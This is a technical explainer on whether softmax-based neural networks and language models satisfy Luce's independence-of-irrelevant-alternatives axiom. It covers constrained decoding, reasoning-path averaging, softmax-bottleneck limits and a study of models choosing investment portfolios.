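# Do neural network architectures imply choice axioms such as independence of irrelevant alternatives?

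## The choice axiom and the softmax formula

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a condition on how a chooser, human or artificial, divides its choices among options. It holds when the odds of choosing one option over another are the same in every set that contains both. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built a theory of choice on it in 1959, and economists and psychologists still use the formula that follows from it. Neural networks that pick one output from several commonly use the same formula, called softmax, as their last step. Using softmax does not by itself imply that a network chooses as Luce's theory requires, because that conclusion needs a further premise that is not part of the formula.

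A cinema is showing a drama and a comedy, and a network that recommends one film from the programme picks the drama 73% of the time and the comedy 27%, odds of about 2.7 to 1. The cinema then adds a documentary, which gets 9% of the recommendations. IIA allows the documentary any share, but it requires the drama and the comedy to split the remaining 91% at the same odds as before. If the documentary draws disproportionately on the drama's share, those odds fall and the network violates the axiom.

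### From scores to odds

The alternatives on offer in one decision form the *option set*, here written $S$. For each option $a$ the network computes a raw score, the *logit* $z_a$, which can be any real number. *Softmax* then makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its logit:

$$P(a,S)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_{b\in S}e^{z_b}}$$

For two options in the same set the denominators cancel. Their odds are $e^{z_a-z_b}$, and the natural logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, is just $z_a-z_b$, measured in nats. (Many systems first divide every logit by a constant, the temperature, which stretches or shrinks all log-odds by the same factor. The formula above has temperature 1.)

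IIA requires that $P(a,S)/P(b,S)=P(a,S')/P(b,S')$ whenever $S$ and $S'$ both contain $a$ and $b$. Because sets have no order, the definition presupposes *order invariance*, meaning that listing the same options in a different order leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a system that reads its options as a list, order invariance is a separate condition.

### Luce's theorem

Luce proved that, when every probability is positive, choices satisfy IIA if and only if each option has a fixed positive strength $v(a)$ such that

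$$P(a,S)=\frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}v(b)}$$

for every option set $S$. The proof is short in both directions.

Suppose the strengths exist. Then the odds between $a$ and $b$ are $v(a)/v(b)$, which doesn't depend on $S$, so IIA holds. Conversely, suppose IIA holds, and let $X$ be the set of all options, assumed finite. Define the strength of an option as its probability when all options are available, $v(a)=P(a,X)$. For any smaller set $S$, IIA gives $P(b,S)=P(a,S)\,v(b)/v(a)$. Summing both sides over every $b$ in $S$ gives $1=P(a,S)\sum_{b\in S} v(b)/v(a)$, which rearranges to the formula. The strengths are unique only up to a common factor, since doubling all of them changes no probability.

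Setting $v(a)=e^{z_a}$ turns the formula into softmax. Every positive number is the exponential of some real number, so the two formulas describe the same choosers. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note this equivalence in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* and add that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists routinely fit the rule to data under the name softmax.

Breitmoser (2018) points out in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* that any one-to-one function onto the positive numbers would work as well as the exponential. The theorem depends instead on each option's score staying fixed when the other options change. Under that condition, a network that squared positive scores and divided each square by the sum of the squares would also satisfy IIA.

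Luce worded his *choice axiom* a little differently. The probability of choosing $a$ from a large set must equal the probability of choosing $a$ from a smaller set inside it, times the probability that a choice from the large set is in the smaller one. For the drama, this gives 0.731 × 0.910 = 0.665. Dividing the equation for one option by the equation for another cancels the second factor and leaves IIA, and the two conditions are equivalent when all probabilities are positive. Softmax with finite logits always gives positive probabilities in exact arithmetic.

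Testing the axiom takes some care over which option sets to observe. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm give a case with four options where the data cover only the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d}. None of these sets lies inside another, so Luce's axiom as he worded it has nothing to check. The theory still makes a prediction. If *a* wins against *d* more often than *b* does, then *a* has the greater strength, and people must choose it more often than *b* from {a, b, c}. Take {a, b, c} away and every possible pattern of data fits the theory. Their general condition, translated into log-odds, is that the log-odds must add up to zero around any closed loop of options linked by shared sets. For this case:

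$$\ln\frac{P(a,\{a,b,c\})}{P(b,\{a,b,c\})}+\ln\frac{P(b,\{b,d\})}{P(d,\{b,d\})}+\ln\frac{P(d,\{a,d\})}{P(a,\{a,d\})}=0$$

### The premise about scores

Luce's theorem requires $v(a)$ to be the same number in every option set. The softmax step doesn't guarantee this, because it takes whatever logits the earlier layers produce. If those layers process the documentary's title before they score the drama, adding the documentary may change the drama's logit. The table shows the film example, first with fixed logits and then with logits that change when the documentary is added.

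| Option set | Logits | Probabilities | Odds, drama to comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drama, comedy | 2, 1 | 0.731, 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Documentary added, old logits unchanged | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 2.72 |
| Documentary added, old logits shifted | 1.6, 1.2, 0 | 0.534, 0.358, 0.108 | 1.49 |

The probabilities in the last row are still computed correctly with softmax, but the log-odds have dropped from 1 nat to 0.4, so the axiom fails.

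The logits can change with the option set, as long as they all change by the same amount. If the documentary had lowered both older logits by 0.5, their difference would still be 1 and the odds would still be 2.72. The exact premise is therefore that the *differences* between logits do not depend on the option set. The simplest way to meet it is to score each option independently of the others.

Economists usually build their models so that an option's score doesn't depend on the other options available. Luce's theorem doesn't specify where the strengths come from. In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, the economist McFadden (1972) took an option's score to be its utility, and this became the standard logit model. The analyst computes that utility from the option's measured attributes, such as the fare and travel time of a bus, often as a weighted sum with weights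 estimated from data. The bus's score depends only on the bus (and perhaps on the traveller), so it cannot change when a tram line opens.

The logit model can also describe a chooser who always takes the best option. On each occasion, an independent random disturbance is added to each option's utility, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow the extreme value distribution, $\mathrm{Prob}(\varepsilon<t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax of the utilities. Breitmoser cites a 1977 proof by Yellott that, among independent and identically distributed disturbances, only this distribution yields IIA. Independent normal disturbances violate the axiom even though every utility stays fixed. The "independence" in the axiom's name is therefore distinct from independence of the noise, and Bjorn and Vuong (1985), in *A note on the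 independence of irrelevant alternatives in probabilistic choice models*, show that the two have no necessary connection.

### Universal logit

Dropping the premise while keeping softmax gives a model that economists call *universal logit*. Each score may now depend on the whole option set:

$$P(a,S)=\frac{e^{u_a(S)}}{\sum_{b\in S}e^{u_b(S)}}$$

This formula can reproduce any positive choice probabilities. Setting $u_a(S)=\ln P(a,S)$ makes each numerator the observed probability and the denominator 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this argument in *DeepHalo* before building a neural network on the formula.

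Suppose a chooser picks *a* 90% of the time when only *a* and *b* are available but, when *c* is added, picks *a* 10% of the time, *b* 80% and *c* 10%. The odds between *a* and *b* have gone from 9 to 1 in favour of *a* to 8 to 1 against. Universal logit fits even this reversal perfectly, with scores of −0.11 for *a* and −2.30 for *b* in the pair, and −2.30, −0.22 and −2.30 for *a*, *b* and *c* in the triple. Knowing only that a system ends in softmax over freely varying scores therefore rules out probabilities of exactly zero and nothing else.

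The fixed-score premise accounts for nearly all of the restriction in Luce's model. If scores can change with the option set, the softmax formula can produce almost any choice probabilities. With ten options, Luce's model has nine free parameters, because one strength can serve as the unit. Allowing separate probabilities for each possible option set requires 4,097.

Economists first used universal logit to test the ordinary logit model. Small (1988), in *Approximate Generalized Extreme Value Models of Discrete Choice*, traces the idea to a 1977 paper by McFadden, Train and Tye. Software for estimating logit models can include a variable whose value for one option depends on the traits of the others, such as the average cost of the options in that option's group. If the ordinary model is right, the estimated weight on such a variable should not differ significantly from zero.

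Another family of tests deletes options from the set and estimates the model again. Under IIA, the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error. McFadden and Hausman developed a well-known test of this type in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model* (1984), and wrote that the axiom was already widely known as a potentially important drawback of the most used model in their field. Small cautions that the power of deletion tests varies widely with which options researchers delete, and that they have little guidance on how to choose. A test can therefore miss a violation of IIA because the researcher deleted an option whose removal would not affect the estimates.

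### When breaking the axiom is reasonable

Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to Luce's model in 1960, now called the red bus/blue bus problem. In Blavatskyy's (2023) version, commuters split evenly between a car and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. Intuitively, half the commuters should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. But Luce's model keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at 1 to 1, and the red bus is as strong as the blue one, so each option gets a third of the commuters. The car's share therefore falls from a half to a third.

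The red bus is a *clone*, an added option that duplicates an existing one. Universal logit can handle it by giving each bus a score of 0 and raising the car's score from 0 to ln 2 when both buses run. But the modeller or the training process then has to represent that the buses are alike, which a fixed score for the car cannot do.

McFadden's *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) uses a version of the example with a pony and two bicycles to show that replacing softmax with another formula does not fix the model as long as the scores ignore similarity. Suppose each option has a fixed score, and its probability rises with that score and falls with its rivals' scores. In the three-way choice the pony gets 1/2 and the first bicycle 1/4, so the pony must have the higher score. The second bicycle should then be chosen less often against the pony than against the first bicycle, but in pairs it gets exactly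 1/2 against each.

Everyone in the pony example can be rational. McFadden imagines a population in which some people have a strong taste for animals and others for machines. People who prefer the pony to one bicycle will almost certainly prefer it to the other as well, so a second bicycle mostly divides the people who would have chosen the first. Each person has a stable ranking, and the violation of IIA appears when the analyst pools their choices.

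A second kind of reasonable violation occurs when the available options carry information. In Amartya Sen's example, a polite guest can take an apple from a fruit basket or take nothing. The guest infers that this is the last apple and leaves it. If the host also offers a different apple, the guest learns that there are several and takes the first. The guest's tastes have not changed, but the odds between "take this apple" and "take nothing" have. The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* summarises a similar argument from *Biology Letters* that some apparently irrational foraging by animals may resemble the best available strategy, because the foods present now are evidence about which foods will turn up later.

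Matějka and McKay reached a related result in 2015 for choosers for whom gathering information takes effort. As Breitmoser describes their model, a chooser who decides optimally what to investigate follows a softmax rule in which option $a$ has the score $\lambda u_a+w_a$. The extra term $w_a$ reflects the chooser's prior beliefs about the option. It also captures similarity between options, so the model allows violations of the choice axiom like the one in the red-bus example. When prior beliefs favour no option, the extra terms cancel and the rule reduces to ordinary logit.

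A defender of the axiom can reply that "take the last apple" and "take one apple of several" are different options, so the guest never faced the same pair twice. This reply has some merit, but if defenders can redescribe the options after every violation, no data could contradict the axiom. A test therefore has to fix in advance what counts as the same option.

It is less clear how often people violate IIA outside examples designed to produce violations. Breitmoser reviews behavioural experiments and argues that the evidence against IIA comes mainly from studies designed around similar options, whereas effects of labelling, position and ordering appear in all sorts of experiments. If so, IIA is a decent approximation for options that differ substantially.

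### Other conditions with similar names

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting includes a condition that is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It applies to rules that combine voters' rankings into one group ranking, and it requires the group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The condition concerns changes in voters' opinions of a third candidate, which can happen while the list of candidates stays the same, and it doesn't involve probabilities. Looking back in 1977, Luce described his own axiom as a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's, which explains the shared name. The film network doesn't combine voters' rankings, so Arrow's theorem has no bearing on whether its odds stay the same.

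There is also a version for a single chooser without randomness, which says that adding an option should never turn a preference for A over B into a preference for B over A. An online essay titled *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* illustrates it with a diner who has ordered steak, hears that the fish is unavailable, and switches to chicken. The essay distinguishes this condition from the logit assumption of the same name. The distinction matters in the film example, where the odds of the drama over the comedy fall from 2.72 to 1.49 but the drama stays ahead. The network therefore satisfies the deterministic condition but violates Luce's axiom, which requires the odds themselves to stay the same.

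The independence axiom of expected utility theory is even further from Luce's axiom. It says that anyone who prefers lottery L to lottery M should also prefer a coin flip between L and some third lottery N to a coin flip between M and N. The third lottery is mixed into both options here, not added as another option. A softmax chooser can satisfy Luce's axiom exactly but violate the independence axiom, for example if its fixed score for each lottery gives too much weight to small chances of a large prize. Conversely, a chooser who scores lotteries by their expected utility plus independent normal noise respects expected utility on average, but its odds between two lotteries change when a third is added.

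## What the output layer of a language model guarantees

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and applies softmax at each step. The options in the formula are therefore the tokens in the model's vocabulary, while the films or investments that a user asks the model to choose between are text in the prompt. Softmax guarantees that removing tokens from the vocabulary leaves the odds among the remaining tokens unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that removing a film from the prompt leaves the odds among the remaining films unchanged.

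### One prompt, one token

Suppose a user asks a language model to make the film choice from the previous section. The prompt lists the drama as A and the comedy as B and asks for a single letter. The model's layers turn this text into a list of $D$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The output layer holds a vector $w_v$ of the same length for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the logit of each token is the dot product $z_v=w_v\cdot h$ and softmax over the whole vocabulary converts the logits into probabilities.

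The vocabulary is usually much larger than $D$, the length of the hidden vector. Olmo 3 8B, for example, has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) examines this model along with other open models.

Say that four tokens carry practically all the probability: "A" with logit 2, "B" with 1, "The" with 0 and "I" with −1. Their probabilities are 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. A programmer who wants only letters can forbid the other tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which makes their exponentials zero. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines this operation formally as a hard mask. Softmax then divides by a smaller sum, and "A" and "B" get 0.731 and 0.269. The odds were 2.72 before and they are 2.72 now. For any two tokens that the mask allows,

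$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=(w_a-w_b)\cdot h$$

and the right-hand side doesn't mention the other tokens. IIA holds here for every network with this output layer, trained or untrained, provided the prompt stays the same and the option sets are sets of tokens.

The two letters together had a probability of 0.881 before the mask. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this the feasible mass, the total probability that the model assigns to allowed tokens. When it is small, masking changes the distribution a great deal. With a feasible mass of 1%, masking multiplies each allowed token's probability by 100, though the odds between allowed tokens stay the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

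Temperature changes the odds, but the axiom still holds. A temperature of $\tau$ divides every log-odds by $\tau$, so the odds of 2.72 become 7.39 at $\tau=0.5$ and 1.65 at $\tau=2$. At any fixed positive temperature, the new odds are the same in every set of allowed tokens. An experimenter who used different temperatures for different option sets would introduce a violation. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model picks the token with the highest logit every time, and the odds are no longer informative.

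Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model sampling at temperature $\tau$ is equivalent to the random chooser of the previous section, with logits as utilities and the disturbances multiplied by $\tau$. But the researcher can read the logits directly from the network instead of inferring them from choices.

Programmers also use the equivalence as a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick. Taking the $k$ largest totals instead of only the largest gives $k$ tokens drawn without replacement, with probabilities renormalised over the remaining tokens after each draw. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites Luce's axiom as a theoretical reason for building its method on this trick. The argument applies to repeated draws from one probability vector and doesn't extend to vectors that a model computes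 from different prompts.

Some common sampling rules break the guarantee, even for single tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k=2$ in the film example, "A" and "B" are allowed and "The" gets probability zero. If the programmer forbids "A", "The" moves into the top two and gets about 27%. Removing "A" has therefore changed the odds of "B" to "The" from infinite to 2.72.

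### Adding an option to the prompt

Now the cinema adds the documentary, and the user adds a line to the prompt that lists it as C. The vocabulary is the same as before, and the token "C" was in it all along. What changes is the hidden vector, because the layers now process a different text. Call the new vector $h'$. The log-odds between "A" and "B" stay the same only if

$$(w_A-w_B)\cdot(h'-h)=0$$

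Training may bring this about, exactly or roughly, for some prompts. Nothing in the output layer requires it.

In Luce's model each option has its own strength. In this prompt, the output vector $w_A$ belongs to the letter A, and it would be the same if A stood for a horror film. Everything the model has computed about the drama reaches the output through $h$, where it is mixed with what the model has computed about the comedy and the documentary. The last layer therefore has no separate place for a fixed score for the drama.

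The table uses the logits from the previous section, which are 2 and 1 for the two-film prompt and 1.6, 1.2 and 0 for the three-film prompt. It excludes all tokens other than the letters.

| Films in the prompt | Letters allowed | Probabilities | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 0.731, 0.269 | 2.72 |
| A, B, C | A, B, C | 0.534, 0.358, 0.108 | 1.49 |
| A, B, C | A, B | 0.599, 0.401 | 1.49 |

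Masking "C" in the three-film prompt does not restore the two-film odds, because the documentary has already affected $h'$. If IIA is tested only by masking letters, it will hold exactly in any model, so the test cannot show how the model treats a longer list of films.

Buchanan and Foster write each logit as a function of the prompt and state that the axioms they test are "not mechanical consequences of the architecture". In the twelve models they studied, adding an investment that was plainly worse than another could change how strongly a model preferred one of the two investments already listed over the other.

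### From tokens to whole answers

Most answers are longer than one token, and users often want them in a fixed format, such as a valid database query. Programs such as XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines enforce the format by tracking the text so far and, at every step, masking each token that could not lead to a valid result. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that this guarantees what the program can emit, "not what the model prefers".

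Each step of masked decoding satisfies IIA, but the odds between complete answers can still be wrong. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its answer with X or Y. After X, only 10% of the probability goes to continuations that the format permits, while after Y all of it does. Without a mask, the model would write a valid answer beginning with X 5% of the time and one beginning with Y 50% of the time, so the odds of X to Y among valid answers should be 1 to 10. With a mask, both tokens are allowed at the first step and remain equally likely. At the second step, the mask removes the invalid continuations of X and scales up the rest to 100%, so the final odds are 1 to 1.

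A single formula covers the general case. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of the complete answer $y$ without a mask, and let $\alpha_t(y)$ be the feasible mass at step $t$ on the way to $y$. Masking divides by the feasible mass at each step, so the probability of the answer becomes

$$q(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t(y)}$$

Valid answers would keep their relative odds if the product in the denominator were the same for all of them, but it usually differs. When an answer forces the model through several improbable tokens, the division cancels their low probabilities at each step.

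*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) gives a starker example, in which the valid answers are strings of five binary digits and a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. Seventeen strings qualify: 00000 and the sixteen that begin with 1. If a model gives all five-digit binary strings equal probability, each valid one should get 1/17 once the invalid ones are excluded. Step-by-step masking instead gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the first digit is 0 with probability 1/2 and only one valid string starts with 0.

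Plain masking leaves out the probability that the model, having written a given token, would go on to complete a valid answer. Multiplying each allowed token's probability by this quantity before renormalising would restore the correct odds. Computing it means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Özgü and colleagues instead estimate it by letting the model write 1,000 unconstrained texts for each format, recording which are valid, and fitting a small statistical model that predicts validity from the masking program's internal state and the candidate token. On grammars for bit-vector expressions and database queries, the corrected output had a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true conditional distribution about four to five times lower than plain masking, at no more than 1.25 times the running time. The small model's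 success suggests that the distortion is real in practical formats and fairly predictable. The distortion may be smaller in other formats, and it would nearly disappear in a format where every first token leaves about the same share of valid continuations.

Wrong odds violate IIA only if they change with the option set. An example from the forum post *shorter tokens are more likely* can be extended to produce a violation. Five speakers, Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn, are equally likely to talk next, and the model writes the first letter of a name as a separate token. The letter A then has a probability of 20%, and B and C have 40% each. If masking restricts the answer to Alice, Bob and Blake, A gets one third and B gets two thirds, which Bob and Blake share equally, so Alice and Bob are equally likely. If masking restricts the answer to Alice and Bob, A still gets one third, but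 Bob gets all of B's two thirds. Removing Blake therefore changes the odds of Alice to Bob from 1:1 to 1:2, although the prompt is the same and the choice of each token satisfies IIA.

The post uses the example to show the effect of sampling rules. If each name were one token, all five would have a probability of 20%, and lowering the temperature would change nothing. With the first letter split off, a temperature of 0.5 squares the letter probabilities before renormalising, so Alice drops to 11% and the others rise to 22% each. Keeping only the top two tokens at each step removes Alice. How the vocabulary splits a name into tokens therefore affects the odds between speakers, even though the model gives them equal probability.

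Some procedures do preserve the odds between whole answers. The simplest is to let the model write without a mask and discard results until one is valid. This conditions the model's distribution on validity, so two valid answers keep the ratio $p(y)/p(y')$ whichever other answers are valid. Another procedure is to compute $p(y)$ for each answer on a list and renormalise once at the end. The first can take a very long time when valid answers are rare, and the second is practical only when the list is short. Like masking a single token, neither guarantees that the odds stay the same when the options in the prompt change.

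### Averaging over reasoning paths

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning differs from one attempt to the next. Each attempt ends in a softmax over the final letter, and the overall probability of a letter is an average across the possible reasoning paths. If path $r$ has probability $\pi_r$ and gives option $a$ the strength $v_r(a)$, then

$$P(a,S)=\sum_r \pi_r\,\frac{v_r(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}v_r(b)}$$

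For example, the film choice could have two equally likely paths. One focuses on serious themes and gives the drama, the comedy and the documentary strengths of 9, 1 and 10. The other focuses on a light evening out and gives them strengths of 1, 9 and 1.

| | Drama (A) | Comedy (B) | Documentary (C) | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious path, without C | 0.90 | 0.10 | | 9 |
| Light path, without C | 0.10 | 0.90 | | 0.11 |
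| Average, without C | 0.50 | 0.50 | | 1 |
| Serious path, with C | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Light path, with C | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average, with C | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

Adding the documentary leaves the odds of drama to comedy unchanged on each reasoning path, but it lowers them from 1 to 0.62 when the probabilities are averaged over the paths. The drama loses more because the documentary takes half the probability on the path where the drama was more likely and only an eleventh on the path where the comedy was more likely. McFadden's population of animal lovers and machine lovers has the same structure, with people in place of reasoning paths.

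The example assumes, in the axiom's favor, that the documentary does not affect which paths the model takes or the strengths along them. In a real prompt it may well affect both. Each path satisfies the axiom and the violation still appears, so making the final step more consistent would not remove it. Averaging leaves the odds of A to B unchanged in two special cases: when those odds are the same on every path, and when C takes the same share on every path.

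With a fixed prompt, the odds depend on how the programmer removes the documentary. Suppose the prompt lists all three films and the model reasons freely. If the programmer forbids the letter C only at the last token, the two paths keep their equal weights and the odds are 1. If the programmer instead discards every attempt that ends in C and tries again, the odds stay at 0.62. The difference again comes from the feasible mass. The serious path puts 50% of its probability on allowed letters and the light path 91%, and a mask at the last token does not account for this, just as it did not account for the lost continuations of X.

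Neither problem arises if the answer is one token long and the model writes nothing before it. Buchanan and Foster set up their experiments that way, so their results describe only a model's immediate response. The same model might choose differently after several paragraphs of reasoning, and the size of the averaging effect would then depend on how much its choices varied from one reasoning path to another.

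### Tokens that can never rank first

The constraints described so far are weak, but the output layer also limits how a language model's logits can vary, because it computes a hundred thousand of them from a few thousand numbers.

The smallest example has three tokens and a hidden vector of a single number $h$. Let the tokens' output vectors be −1, 0.3 and 1, so the logits are $-h$, $0.3h$ and $h$. If $h$ is positive, the third token has the highest logit. If $h$ is negative, the first does, and at zero all three tie. The middle token therefore never has the highest logit on its own, whatever the prompt or the earlier layers. Its probability peaks at about 34%, at $h\approx0.31$, where the third token has 43%. The layer can produce only two of the six strict rankings of the three tokens.

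A token can never be more probable than every other token if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others' vectors, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. In the example, 0.3 is 35% of −1 plus 65% of 1. The token's logit is then the same weighted average of the other logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the token's probability can never go above one half. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved this for language models in *Stolen Probability*. They give the example of "the United States of", after which a model should be nearly certain of "America" but could not be if that word's vector were inside the convex hull of the others.

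They then used an approximate method to look for such words in two small models of the time. In one of them, with 50 dimensions, the top 500 words classed as interior reached an average maximum probability of 0.004%, against 44.3% for the top 500 other words. With 200 dimensions, the method classed fewer words as interior, and their average maximum rose to 40% in the stronger of the two models. The restriction seemed to weaken as models grew.

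In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) tested 150 models in actual use for tokens that can never rank first. Their exact method searches for a hidden vector that would put a given token first. If a quick search fails, a linear programme determines whether such a vector exists within generous limits on its size. They found tokens that could never rank first in 13 models, all translation models from a single collection. None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had any. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and artefacts of text processing, and Grivas and colleagues did not expect them to matter for translation quality.

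Their analysis also covers output layers that add a constant, or bias, to each token's logit. With a bias of 0.5, the middle token in the example above ranks first for any $h$ between about −0.38 and 0.71. Demeter and colleagues had argued that biases leave the bound in place. That is right in a weaker sense, because the middle token's odds against the leading rival cannot exceed $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

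Later work has studied complete rankings, not just first place, and found that the output layer restricts them severely. Finlayson and colleagues (2026) generated a random output layer with seven tokens and three dimensions, which could produce 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings. Models of realistic size can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible rankings, and that fraction differs from model to model. They also took full rankings from the small model Pythia 70M and tested whether other output layers could produce them. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the model could no longer produce any of its earlier full rankings. A long enough list of tokens in order of probability can therefore serve as a signature of the model. The layer hardly restricts very short lists, or which token comes first.

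Another signature comes from the step just before the output layer, where nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length. This puts the vector on a sphere, which the output layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that the distance of a set of probabilities from each model's ellipse identified which of several open models had produced it. Because of the rescaling, the trained weights also fix a maximum and a minimum for the log-odds between any two tokens, whatever the prompt.

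None of this makes a model obey IIA. Answering a question with three options requires only the logits of "A", "B" and "C". If their three output vectors are linearly independent, as one would expect in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some hidden vector produces any desired combination of the three logits, within the limit on the hidden vector's length. The layer therefore allows the odds between two options to stay the same or to reverse when another option is added to the prompt.

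Researchers disagree about how much the shortage of dimensions matters for language in general. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) gave the problem its name and conjectured that natural language needs more dimensions than models have. Evidence from 2026 mostly points the other way:

- Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.
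- *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) contains a theorem that $2k$ dimensions are necessary and sufficient to represent every even split among $k$ tokens. Ten equally good next words need 20 dimensions, however large the vocabulary, though the theorem assumes that the network can tune its hidden vectors with unlimited precision.
- *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) took the next-token frequencies that actually occur in a sample of training text and fitted them with unrestricted hidden vectors of 2,560 dimensions. The fit was far better than the trained models achieved, so the output layer was not their main source of error. Whether this holds for larger samples is an open question.

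Training may fail to find a solution that the output layer can represent. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) demonstrates this with an invented language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A network with two or more dimensions can predict this language almost perfectly if its weights are chosen by hand. When Godey and Artzi trained a 576-dimensional network on the language, it learned the pattern with small vocabularies. With 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried, and its output was mostly incoherent.

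Their explanation is that training sends one correction per logit backwards through the same narrow layer, which has to compress them into as many numbers as the hidden vector has. In five families of real models, this compression removed 95 to 99% of the corrections' magnitude. Widening only the output layer of a two-billion-parameter model from 32 to 4,096 dimensions let it reach the same error up to 16 times faster. So a proof that some output layer could express choices that satisfy IIA, or choices that violate it, would not establish which kind a trained model makes.

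## Twelve language models choosing between investment portfolios

The output layer doesn't determine whether a model's odds between two options stay the same when the prompt lists another, so this has to be measured. In a July 2026 preprint, the economists Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios and checked whether adding a third, plainly inferior portfolio changed the odds between the first two. It did in every model whose probabilities they could read directly. It is harder to tell which models violate the axiom most, because the study's score also depends on how large a model's logits generally are.

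### The choice task

In a typical prompt, Buchanan and Foster described two portfolios for the coming year and asked the model for a single letter. One portfolio might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation represents risk because it measures how widely returns vary around the expected value. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next token was the model's choice. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with expected returns of 2 to 18% and standard deviations of 10 to 55%.

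Seven of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read their logits. One run per prompt gives their exact log-odds. The other five are proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers asked the OpenAI and Anthropic models each question repeatedly and counted the answers. Google's model returned probabilities for its first token, so most of its tests needed only one query per prompt.

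Many language models favour whichever option comes first. To remove this bias, the researchers presented each pair twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time, and took half the difference between the two log-odds of A over B:

$$\Delta z=\tfrac12\left(\Delta u-\Delta u^{\text{swapped}}\right)$$

Suppose a model prefers one portfolio to another by 2 nats and also favors whichever is listed first by 1 nat. Its log-odds of choosing A, the first option, are 3 when A is the preferred portfolio and −1 when B is. Half the difference between these is 2, which is the model's preference with the effect of order removed. The study applied a similar correction to prompts with three portfolios.

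### Six tests

Logits are real numbers, so the logits from a single prompt can't rank A over B, B over C and C over A. But rankings from separate prompts can form such a cycle, just as the odds can change from one prompt to the next. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the axioms as restrictions that a trained model may or may not satisfy, and they score each axiom from 0 to 1.

| Test | Options in the prompt | Score |
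|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two portfolios | Probability that the next token is one of the listed letters |
| Reflexivity | A portfolio and an identical copy | 1 if both letters are equally likely, close to 0 if one gets nearly everything |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio and another with a lower return and higher risk | Share of pairs in which the better one is more probable |
| Transitivity | Three portfolios, compared in pairs | Share of chains (first over second, second over third) in which the first also beats the third |
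| Continuity | A fixed portfolio against a series running from a worse one to a better one | Share of series in which the preference crosses over on the way |
| IIA | Two portfolios, then the same two plus one worse than both | 1 if the odds between the first two stay the same, lower the more they change |

Completeness here is the same quantity as feasible mass in the previous section. The IIA test seems to be a late addition, since Buchanan and Foster (2026) listed only completeness, monotonicity and transitivity in *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, a set of conference slides with results still pending.

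The decoy in the IIA test has a lower return and a higher risk than both original portfolios, so it gives no obvious reason to favour either. In the best-known decoy experiments with people, the added option is clearly worse than only one of the originals, and people then choose that original more often.

### The IIA index

Let $D$ be the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios when the third appears. The index for one comparison is

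$$I=\frac{2}{1+e^{|D|}}$$

The score $I$ equals 1 when the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the size of the change in log-odds, $|D|$, grows. Solving for the change gives $|D|=\ln(2/I-1)$. The highest score in the study, 0.920, corresponds to a change of about 0.16 nats, which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.17. The lowest, 0.122, corresponds to about 2.7 nats, or a factor of 15.

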